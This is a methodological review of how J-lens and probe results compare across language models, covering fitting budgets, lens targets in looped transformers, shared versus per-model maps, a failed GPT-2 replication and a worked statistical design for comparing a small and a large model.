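|---|---|---|
| 150–450 | 134,400–403,200 | 0.145–0.153 |
| 600 | 537,600 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 716,800 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 896,000 | 0.248 |

With fewer than 450 examples per dimension, this model appears to have almost no signal. From 600, the signal is clear, and the score is still rising at 1,000. The spread across seeds doesn't help identify the misleading result. Its standard deviation was 0.005 at 150 examples per dimension and 0.020 at 600, so the misleading result looked more precise than the better one. Because every seed trains on the same tokens, all of them can end up near the same poor direction.

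The reason for the jump in score is less clear. A shortage of data relative to width shouldn't matter at this point, because by the least-squares formula, 150 independent examples per dimension already bring the excess error below 1%. The number of updates may explain the jump better. With 20 passes in batches of 4,096, the probe gets about 660 updates at the smallest budget, 2,000 at 450 examples per dimension and 2,600 at 600. Gradient descent is slow to learn directions in which the hidden states vary little, and Carmichael found that the probe's direction in GPT-2 is almost perpendicular to the directions in which they vary most.

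The variety of the text could matter too. WikiText articles average several thousand tokens, so if the fitting tokens came from whole articles, the smallest budget covered only a few dozen articles. A sweep that fixes the number of updates, as Du and Ma's did, would separate the two explanations.

### Whether the budgets were matched

Carmichael describes the comparisons across sizes as using matched budgets of examples per dimension, each above the model's own threshold. The stated settings don't quite fit this description, since most models got 350 examples per dimension, but Qwen2.5-0.5B got 600 and Gemma-3-1B got 150. At 350, Qwen2.5-0.5B would have scored about 0.15, which would have placed it among the collapsed models. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B has a full published sweep, so the other models' thresholds are mostly unknown.

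Carmichael attributes the exception to models narrower than about 1,000 dimensions needing more data per dimension. But the smallest GPT-2 and the two smallest Pythia models are narrower than Qwen2.5-0.5B, and they scored 0.29–0.38 at 350. The threshold seems to depend on something other than width.

The case for Gemma's lower budget is also weak. Carmichael takes its score of 0.388, the highest in the study, as a sign that 150 examples per dimension were enough. But an untrained probe with random weights scored 0.213 on the same states. Gemma's high score therefore comes partly from random directions, which makes it weak evidence that the fit had enough data.

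Pythia-410M may be the most important case. Carmichael states that the collapsed models stay collapsed at token counts well above the range where the signal appeared. But at the default budget, 410M got 358,400 tokens, fewer than the 403,200 at which Qwen2.5-0.5B still showed almost nothing. The standard deviation of 410M's scores across seeds was only 0.001, which could equally well result from too small a budget. 410M therefore needs its own sweep, although the comparison with Qwen doesn't show that it has a hidden signal, because the threshold varies between models. Without that sweep, the evidence for a collapsing architecture in Pythia comes only from the 1.4B design, which was trained twice.

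The Llama results are better supported. At the default budget, Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the low score, got about 1.08 million tokens and Qwen2.5-3B got 717,000, which is the same amount per dimension. The difference in scores is probably real for this recipe, but another experiment in the paper is a reason for caution. When Carmichael fitted the probe for Qwen2.5-3B on general web text, it scored −0.021 on web text, while the probe fitted on Wikipedia scored 0.190 on the same kind of text. The signal was present, but fitting on web text didn't recover it. A score near zero can therefore come from the fit even when the model has a clear signal, and training more flexible probes on the same tokens doesn't rule this out.

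### Rankings that reverse with more data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors* that the result of such a comparison can depend on how many examples are used to fit the probe. Each representation has a curve showing the probe's loss on new data against the number of fitting examples. A study with a fixed budget compares the curves at one point, so if they cross, the budget determines which representation looks better. Description length has the same weakness, because it adds up the loss along the curve only up to the size of the dataset.

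The simple model from earlier shows how a crossing can arise between two sizes. Suppose the wide model has the stronger signal, with s = 1 against 0.8 for the narrow one:

| Examples | Accuracy, d = 896, s = 0.8 | Accuracy, d = 4,096, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 66% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 79% | 84% |

The curves cross at about 3,400 examples, so two careful studies, one with 2,000 examples and one with 10,000, would reach opposite conclusions about which model represents the answer more clearly.

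Carmichael's figures contain a possible reversal in the other direction, with the larger model ahead at about 350,000 tokens and the smaller one ahead when both have more. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.194 with about 348,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about 0.15 with similar amounts. With 896,000 tokens the small model reached 0.248, above the 0.214 that the large one reached with 1.8 million. The 0.214 is uncertain because four of the large model's seven seeds scored near 0.185 and the other three near 0.251.

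Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss, ε, instead of fixing the amount of data. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples a probe needs to bring its expected loss on new data down to ε. A related measure, surplus description length, adds up only the part of the loss above ε, so it stops growing once the loss reaches ε.

The same idea works with accuracy. In the table's example, reaching 70% takes about 1,060 examples in the narrow model and about 1,550 in the wide one. Reaching 80% takes about 9,900 in the wide model and is impossible in the narrow one. The ranking still depends on a choice, but choosing how accurate a reading must be to be useful is easier to defend than using however many prompts were available.

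### Three meanings of a matched budget

"Matched fits" can mean that every model got the same prompts, the same number of examples per dimension, or enough data for its fit to stop improving. These kinds of matching can lead to different conclusions about the same models.

Using the same prompts for every model keeps the texts, topics and balance of labels the same, as well as the number of updates if the batch size and number of passes are fixed. It doesn't remove the error from having fewer examples per dimension in a wider model. For example, Ruscio and Thompson's fixed pool of 1,500 records provides about 1.5 examples per dimension in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.3 in the largest. On properly held-out data, a decline with size is hard to interpret because having fewer examples per dimension could have caused it. An increase with size is more convincing because it happened despite this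 disadvantage.

For a J-lens, the natural choice is to use the same number of prompts for each model, because each prompt provides a complete matrix whatever the model's width. The sampling error may still differ between models, but it doesn't depend on width the way a regression's error does.

Using the same number of examples per dimension suits an unpenalised regression, because it roughly equalises the estimation error relative to the noise. But it also gives a probe at 4,096 dimensions 4.6 times as many examples as one at 896, including more of the rare answers. If the number of passes is fixed, the wider model's probe also gets more updates. At Carmichael's default, the probe for the smallest GPT-2 gets about 1,300 updates and the one for Qwen2.5-14B about 8,800. If training length caused the jump in the budget sweep, this rule favours wide models. Width can also overstate how many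 coefficients the data must determine, especially when the fit has a ridge penalty and the states vary mostly along a few hundred directions.

A researcher can avoid having to know the right unit by adding data and training for each model until its reported result stops changing, then comparing the final values. The budgets can end up very different. This rules out a shortage of examples or updates as an explanation, but the differences in layer distance, answer tokens, question sets and the layer search remain, as does any bias from a penalty that grows with the data.

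The main danger is a false plateau. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score was flat while the data tripled from 150 to 450 examples per dimension, and most researchers would have stopped there. One safeguard is to add a weak artificial signal of known strength to the cached states, along a low-variance direction, and check that the same fit recovers it in every model. If the fit recovers the signal in the small model but not in the large one, a low score for the large model isn't yet evidence about that model. When the data run out before the curves flatten, publishing the curves is better than ranking the models by their last points.

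## Comparisons across models under matched protocols

Published comparisons usually match some parts of the fit across models and let others differ. The parts that differ largely determine how much of the conclusion holds, and they can be as basic as which state a lens uses as its target.

### Looped models and the choice of target

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted J-lenses to two looped models and an ordinary one:

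| Model | Parameters | How the layers run | Layer runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 64 layers, once each | 64 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 layers, four times | 192 |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 2 layers once, 4 layers 16 times, 2 layers once | 68 |

Each run of a layer counted as a separate layer, and the original fitting code was unchanged. The fits for all three models used the same 1,000 WikiText-103 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first 16 positions of each prompt.

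Matching the prompts was not enough. Wang and Reid first used the final state as the target in every model, as one would for an ordinary transformer. In Ouro, the lens then showed punctuation throughout the first three loops. This was a flaw in the lens, not evidence that those loops hold no concepts. Ouro's first loop ends 144 layer runs before the final state, whereas no layer in Qwen is more than 63 from its final state.

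Effects that differ between prompts cancel in the average, and most of them cancel over long distances. Ouro's average Jacobian was 1.24 times the size of an identity matrix one layer run before its target, but only 0.13–0.3 times that size more than a loop away.

Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for each loop, with the end of that loop as its target, and compared layers only when they were the same distance from their targets. Loop ends are a sensible choice in Ouro because its training applies the unembedding at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid tried these lenses on the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The first loop's lens showed words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", while the lenses from the second loop on showed "Italy", which the prompt never mentions.

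The placement of lens targets caused a subtler error in Huginn. Wang and Reid first used four targets, spread over the model's 16 recurrences, and counted the words they could read with their lenses at each depth for one prompt. The count rose with depth because later layers happened to be closer to their targets, which made the model appear to accumulate concepts gradually. When they put a target at the end of every recurrence, the total rose from 638 to 1,622 and the count was roughly flat through the middle of the model. The same error could affect a comparison between a shallow and a deep ordinary model.

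### Why overall agreement is a poor check

One obvious way to validate a lens is to map a state forward and measure how closely the result resembles the state the model actually reaches. Wang and Reid compared this measure with a more specific test. They chose pairs of states from the boot riddle that both represented Italy, according to separate checks, and asked whether "Italy" was still recoverable after the mapping:

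| Path | Layers apart | Cosine similarity | Does "Italy" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to the end of that loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The path that lost Italy had a higher overall similarity than the Qwen path that kept it. Qwen's mapped states also gave the model's own top token only 2% of the time. Overall similarity depends on thousands of directions, while a single concept may occupy only a few, so averaging can preserve the concept while canceling most other directions, or do the reverse.

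Wang and Reid attribute the loss to the loop boundary. They say Ouro converts its state into a form the unembedding can read, and the next loop then converts it back nonlinearly. This is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. The test follows one concept in one prompt, and in Ouro the paths that cross a boundary are also the longest. Only the Qwen row separates the effect of distance from the effect of crossing a boundary, and it comes from another model.

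Their editing experiments are stronger evidence. They swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Editing loops 2–4 of Ouro changed 38% of answers, but editing loop 2 alone changed 21%. When editing loop 2 alone failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place.

The same edit changed 42% of answers in Qwen. Ouro therefore looks as easy to edit as Qwen if the edit covers three loops, and half as easy if it covers one. Neither is the only fair comparison. Edit strength is also hard to match across model sizes. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* reports that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models, which needed edits at fewer layers.

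Lenses fitted by the same procedure can also capture more of one model's state than another's. Combinations of up to 50 J-lens vectors accounted for 4.3% of the variance in Qwen's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 21.5% in Ouro's. When Wang and Reid asked the models to keep a list of words in mind, the lens recovered 0.7 words from Qwen, 1.8 from Huginn and 2.4 from Ouro. A different counting method with the same lenses gave 2.0, 3.6 and 4.9. Qwen, the largest model, had the lowest count with both methods, but Wang and Reid sensibly interpret these numbers as limits of the lens rather than of the models' memory.

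The convergence check measured how far the running average moved as prompts were added, which is a lenient test. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, the last 100 of 1,000 prompts move the average by only about a third of the error that remains. Refitting on different prompts would have been a better test, though sampling error probably can't explain effects this large.

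The larger limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the three models differ in size and training as well as looping. The study is therefore weak evidence about what looping itself does, though it is good evidence about how to read each model. Wang and Reid also make a cleaner comparison by repeating the whole pipeline on a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning. Edits across three loops changed 35% of that model's answers, and edits in loop 2 alone changed 17%, so the pattern persists after that training.

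### One map for both models, or one for each

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models that share an architecture but have different training histories, at sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the 20 top-ranked tokens from a J-lens, and another language model judged how many named harmful goals or methods relevant to the prompt. They averaged this count over 800 prompts, four positions and the layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth, and reported one model's average minus the other's.

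Each model had its own lens, fitted on 1,000 samples of general text. To test the fit, Yang and colleagues refitted both 4B lenses on three disjoint slices of 333 samples. The contrasts were 0.117, 0.123 and 0.119, compared with 0.121 from the original lenses. The slices seem to divide up the original 1,000 samples, which would partly explain why the results are close to 0.121. But the slices don't overlap, so their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which samples were used.

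Other sources of uncertainty are much larger. The 95% interval from resampling prompts runs from 0.049 to 0.198. The contrast also varies between training runs. The fit checks use one run per size, and the run at 0.5B gave a contrast of 0.111, compared with an average of about 0.07 over three runs.

Yang and colleagues also varied the map itself:

| Map | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate J-lens for each model in the pair | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
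| One J-lens for both, fitted before fine-tuning | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

Like a shared translator, a shared map rules out separate fits as the cause of the contrast. But fine-tuning changes the later layers as well as the hidden states, and a map fitted before fine-tuning doesn't reflect the changes to the later layers. The map may also suit one model better than the other. If training moved one model further from the starting point, the map's readings of that model are probably less accurate, which would affect the contrast.

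A separate map follows each model's own later layers, so it is the better choice for asking how each model would respond to its own states. The cost is that the contrast then mixes two kinds of change. For models A and B with states h_A and h_B, and a shared map J,

J_A h_A − J_B h_B = J(h_A − h_B) + (J_A − J)h_A − (J_B − J)h_B

The first term on the right is the difference in states, read through the shared map, and the other two terms come from the maps. At 4B, switching from the shared map to separate ones cut the contrast from 0.302 to 0.121, so the differences between maps seem to offset more than half of the difference in states. This estimate is rough because counts of top tokens don't add up like vectors. Reading each model's states with each of the two maps would show which map is responsible.

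All four positions also lie within each model's own response, so some of the contrast may come from the two models having written different words, whichever map the researcher uses.

The choice of map changes the comparison across sizes. The 7B contrast is 1.8 times the 0.5B contrast with a shared map, but slightly smaller than the 0.5B contrast with separate maps. Each shared map covers only one pair, because a map fits only one width. The top 20 tokens held a median of 82% of the lens's probability at 0.5B and 97% at 7B, so lists of equal length cover different amounts of the reading. The results support a positive contrast at each size in these runs, but not a trend with size.

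### A failed replication on GPT-2

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, two old base models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test compared the ranks that the two lenses gave to the model's own top-ranked token on 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer the two lenses were effectively tied, with median ranks of 220 and 221.

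In the small model's early layers, the J-lens's median rank for the right token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. Increasing the fitting data from 30 sequences to 150 hardly helped. Skipping the first positions of each sequence when fitting reduced the J-lens's average early-layer rank about 20-fold, from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32, but the J-lens was still worse than the logit lens.

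The usual reply is that the J-lens isn't built for next-token agreement, and it did worst of the three lenses on that measure at most depths in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. Wang and Reid also refuse to judge a long-range lens by such scores. On this view, the GPT-2 result partly agrees with the original study.

Another weakness of the rank score is that it rewards common tokens. In one variant of the test, setting all but the largest 1% of the J-lens's entries to zero made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top predictions across the 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

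The reply explains the low score but doesn't show that the lens works on GPT-2. One test came closer to the J-lens's purpose by scoring tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens still did worse, by 8–9 nats in the small model, or a factor of at least 3,000 in probability. But this test also measures prediction, and concept recovery and swaps would be more informative because the original claims are based on them.

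*Anthropic's J-Lens* describes a separate fit on GPT-2-medium in which the raw J-lens again predicted the next token less well than the logit lens. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix raised its score at layer 12 to 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because a large enough multiple turns the adjusted lens into the logit lens. If the multiple is tuned on the same examples used for scoring, the adjusted lens is therefore very unlikely to score below the logit lens. Some of the samples were also as small as 32.

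Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. *DANGERLENS* reports a case where the J-lens separates two 0.5B models and the logit lens doesn't, although a larger separation isn't necessarily more accurate. In one selected example, *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive demonstration, applies a fitted lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B with a French prompt about the season after summer. In the middle layers, the J-lens ranks "season" near first, while the logit lens ranks it 999th or lower. The commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues also include an independent replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the original findings on an open-weight model.

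GPT-2 may be a poor model on which to look for an improvement, because the logit lens works unusually well there. The failed replication differed from the original in model size, training and scoring criterion, so it can't show which of these matters. It does show that we shouldn't assume a J-lens's advantage on one model and one test will hold elsewhere. The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, which seems a reasonable standard for a model on which nobody has yet validated it.

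### Probe curves for Pythia and OLMo-2

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracks probe accuracy through the pretraining of two model families. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and asks for the task paired with one name. A logistic probe predicts that task from the hidden state at the last token. With six pairs in the prompt, guessing at random among the listed tasks gives 16.7% accuracy.

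The Pythia comparison used a fixed middle layer in each model, so deeper models gained nothing from a layer search. Regularisation was chosen within the fitting data, and the probes were tested on separate data. By the end of training, the probes reached 65–71% in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models but stayed close to 16.7% at 160M and 410M. A separate analysis that chose the layer on validation data never got above 15% at 410M, so the difference between the small and large models looks real for this task, rather than the result of a poor choice of layer for the small ones.

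The three larger models show no clear trend with size, and the choice of protocol matters more than size does. A second implementation, with its own trials and a layer chosen on separate data, reached 97% in the 1.4B model. Two reasonable protocols differ by at least 26 points on that model, while the three larger models differ by at most 6 points under a single protocol.

The OLMo-2 results are much harder to use. The release contains summary scores but not the script that produced them. The final scores are 2.33 times the random baseline for the 1B model, 1.20 times for 7B and 1.58 times for 13B. These scores don't establish that larger OLMo models are harder to read, because the 7B series covers only six checkpoints and stops early in training, and nobody can check how the trials were built or how the layers were chosen. Layer choice is a practical concern because an older Pythia plot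 from the same project chose its layers by test accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha exclude that plot and treat the OLMo curves as descriptive only. Without the script, readers can't attribute a difference between the Pythia and OLMo curves to the model families.

Comparisons with probes can also use one shared map or fit a separate map to each model. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7B OLMo model through reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Refitting therefore removed about half of the decline. They caution that this comparison doesn't cleanly separate rotated information from lost information.

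Another of their comparisons, within a single model, is confounded by a difference in width. They tested whether the final state of Pythia-1.4B contains information about the right answer that the scores for the 25 candidate answers have lost, by fitting the same kind of classifier to both. On 193 late-checkpoint errors, the classifier identified the right answer 14.0% of the time from the state and 18.1% from the scores, and a more sensitive measure found no clear difference. But each fit used only 500 examples, 20 per candidate, which gives 20 examples per dimension for the 25 scores and 0.24 for the 2,048-dimensional state. A fit with more examples might still reveal an advantage for the state.

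### Ready-made lenses with different recipes

Downloading two published lenses is much easier than fitting them, but published lenses can be fitted in very different ways. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, Neuronpedia's released lenses use 1,000 prompts, and about 100 are enough for a useful first lens. The *prabodha-lenses* lenses for models such as Llama-3.2-1B use only 16. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so a lens fitted on 16 prompts has about eight times the sampling error of one fitted on 1,000, all else equal.

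Two unrelated collections even share the name *jspace-lenses*. One covers Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, and the other covers Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares them with the Inkling lens and with *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which provides lenses of several types:

| Published lenses | Prompts | Fitting text | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | 25 | pile-10k, a mixed sample | target is the last layer but one, skips 4 positions |
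| *jspace-lenses*, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 | 75 or 100 | WikiText-103 | exact Jacobians |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | 250 | WikiText-103 | exact Jacobians of a compressed 4-bit model |
| *jspace-lenses*, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 | 1,000 | varied prompts | randomised, 32 projections per prompt |

The choice of estimator can matter as much as the number of prompts. *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* provides an exact lens for a model that also has a randomised one. At this model's width of 3,584, the random projections add noise at least 33% as large as the matrix itself. Even if both lenses used the same prompts, their cosine similarity would be no higher than about 0.95, while lenses from two nearby training checkpoints of Olmo had a similarity of 0.97. Anyone comparing lenses from different estimators could therefore mistake the noise for a change in the model.

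Some files can be compared fairly. The Gemma collection includes Gemma-4-12B and a modified version of it, each with 75 prompts from the same corpus. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* pairs the standard J-lens with its modified-gradient variant, using the same forward pass for both. For most other comparisons, refitting both lenses with one recipe is safer. Publishers can help users estimate the noise by including lenses from two disjoint halves of the prompts, as Inkling's publishers did.

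### A worked design for a small and a large model

Suppose we want to know whether the answer to a simple question is easier to read from a larger model's hidden states. We compare two models from the same family. The small one has 24 layers and a width of 896, and the large one has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A typical prompt is "Anna was born in 1962 and Ben in 1957. Is Anna older than Ben?", and we fit a logistic probe to read the yes-or-no answer from the hidden state at the last prompt token.

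A program can generate as many of these questions as the fit needs, drawing names from a list of 200 and choosing new years for each question. Half of the questions should ask whether the first person is younger. Otherwise "yes" would always mean that the first person was born earlier, and we couldn't tell whether the probe reads the answer or the order of births.

Both models get the same prompts in the same format. We set aside 1,000 questions for validation and 2,000 for testing before fitting anything. We report the results separately for questions that both models answer correctly, since the large model will probably answer more questions correctly overall.

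The fitting budgets can differ between models. A reasonable starting point is 11 examples per dimension, or about 10,000 questions for the small model and 45,000 for the large one. We then double each budget until two doublings in a row change the validation score by less than a point. A logistic probe with a fixed penalty has a single best solution, so running the solver to convergence ensures that the number of updates doesn't explain a difference between the models. We choose each model's penalty on validation questions from the same list of options, scaled with the amount of data. To guard against a false plateau, we add a weak artificial signal to both sets of states and check that the fits recover it.

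To choose the layer, we fit probes at 12 evenly spaced depths in each model, select the one that scores best on the validation questions, and score only that one on the test questions. This way, we search the same number of layers in each model. Publishing all 12 validation scores would show whether the choice of depth matters.

We then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and depth, on five disjoint fitting sets per model. These invented test accuracies show how to read the results:

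| Model | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 | Refit 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 80% | 79% | 77% | 81% | 79% |
| Large | 84% | 83% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 84% |

The two models' averages differ by 5 points. With only one fit per model, the measured gap could have been anywhere from 1 point (82% against 81%) to 9 points (86% against 77%). Each model's refits have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1.0 point.

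The choice of test questions adds uncertainty that refitting doesn't measure. If exactly one of the two probes is right on 25% of the 2,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.1 points. Combining it with the standard error from refitting gives about 1.5 points, so the gap is 3.3 standard errors. With a single fit per model, the combined standard error would be 2.5 points, and the same gap would be only 2 standard errors.

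We also refit both probes on control labels. We assign each name a random "yes" or "no" and label every question according to the first name that appears in it. If both models score about 55% on the control, the 5-point gap on the real labels is unlikely to come from one probe being more flexible. If the large model scores 70% and the small one 55%, the large model's probe is much better at learning arbitrary labels. We should then compress both models' states to the same number of coordinates, without using the labels, and check whether the 5-point gap remains.

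A clear gap between these two models could still come from something other than size, such as different training data or an unusual training run. Testing for a size effect requires several sizes from the same family and, where possible, more than one training run at each size. The comparison must then account for variation between training runs as well as between refits, because refitting a probe on the same two models doesn't show how much the result would vary with another training run.
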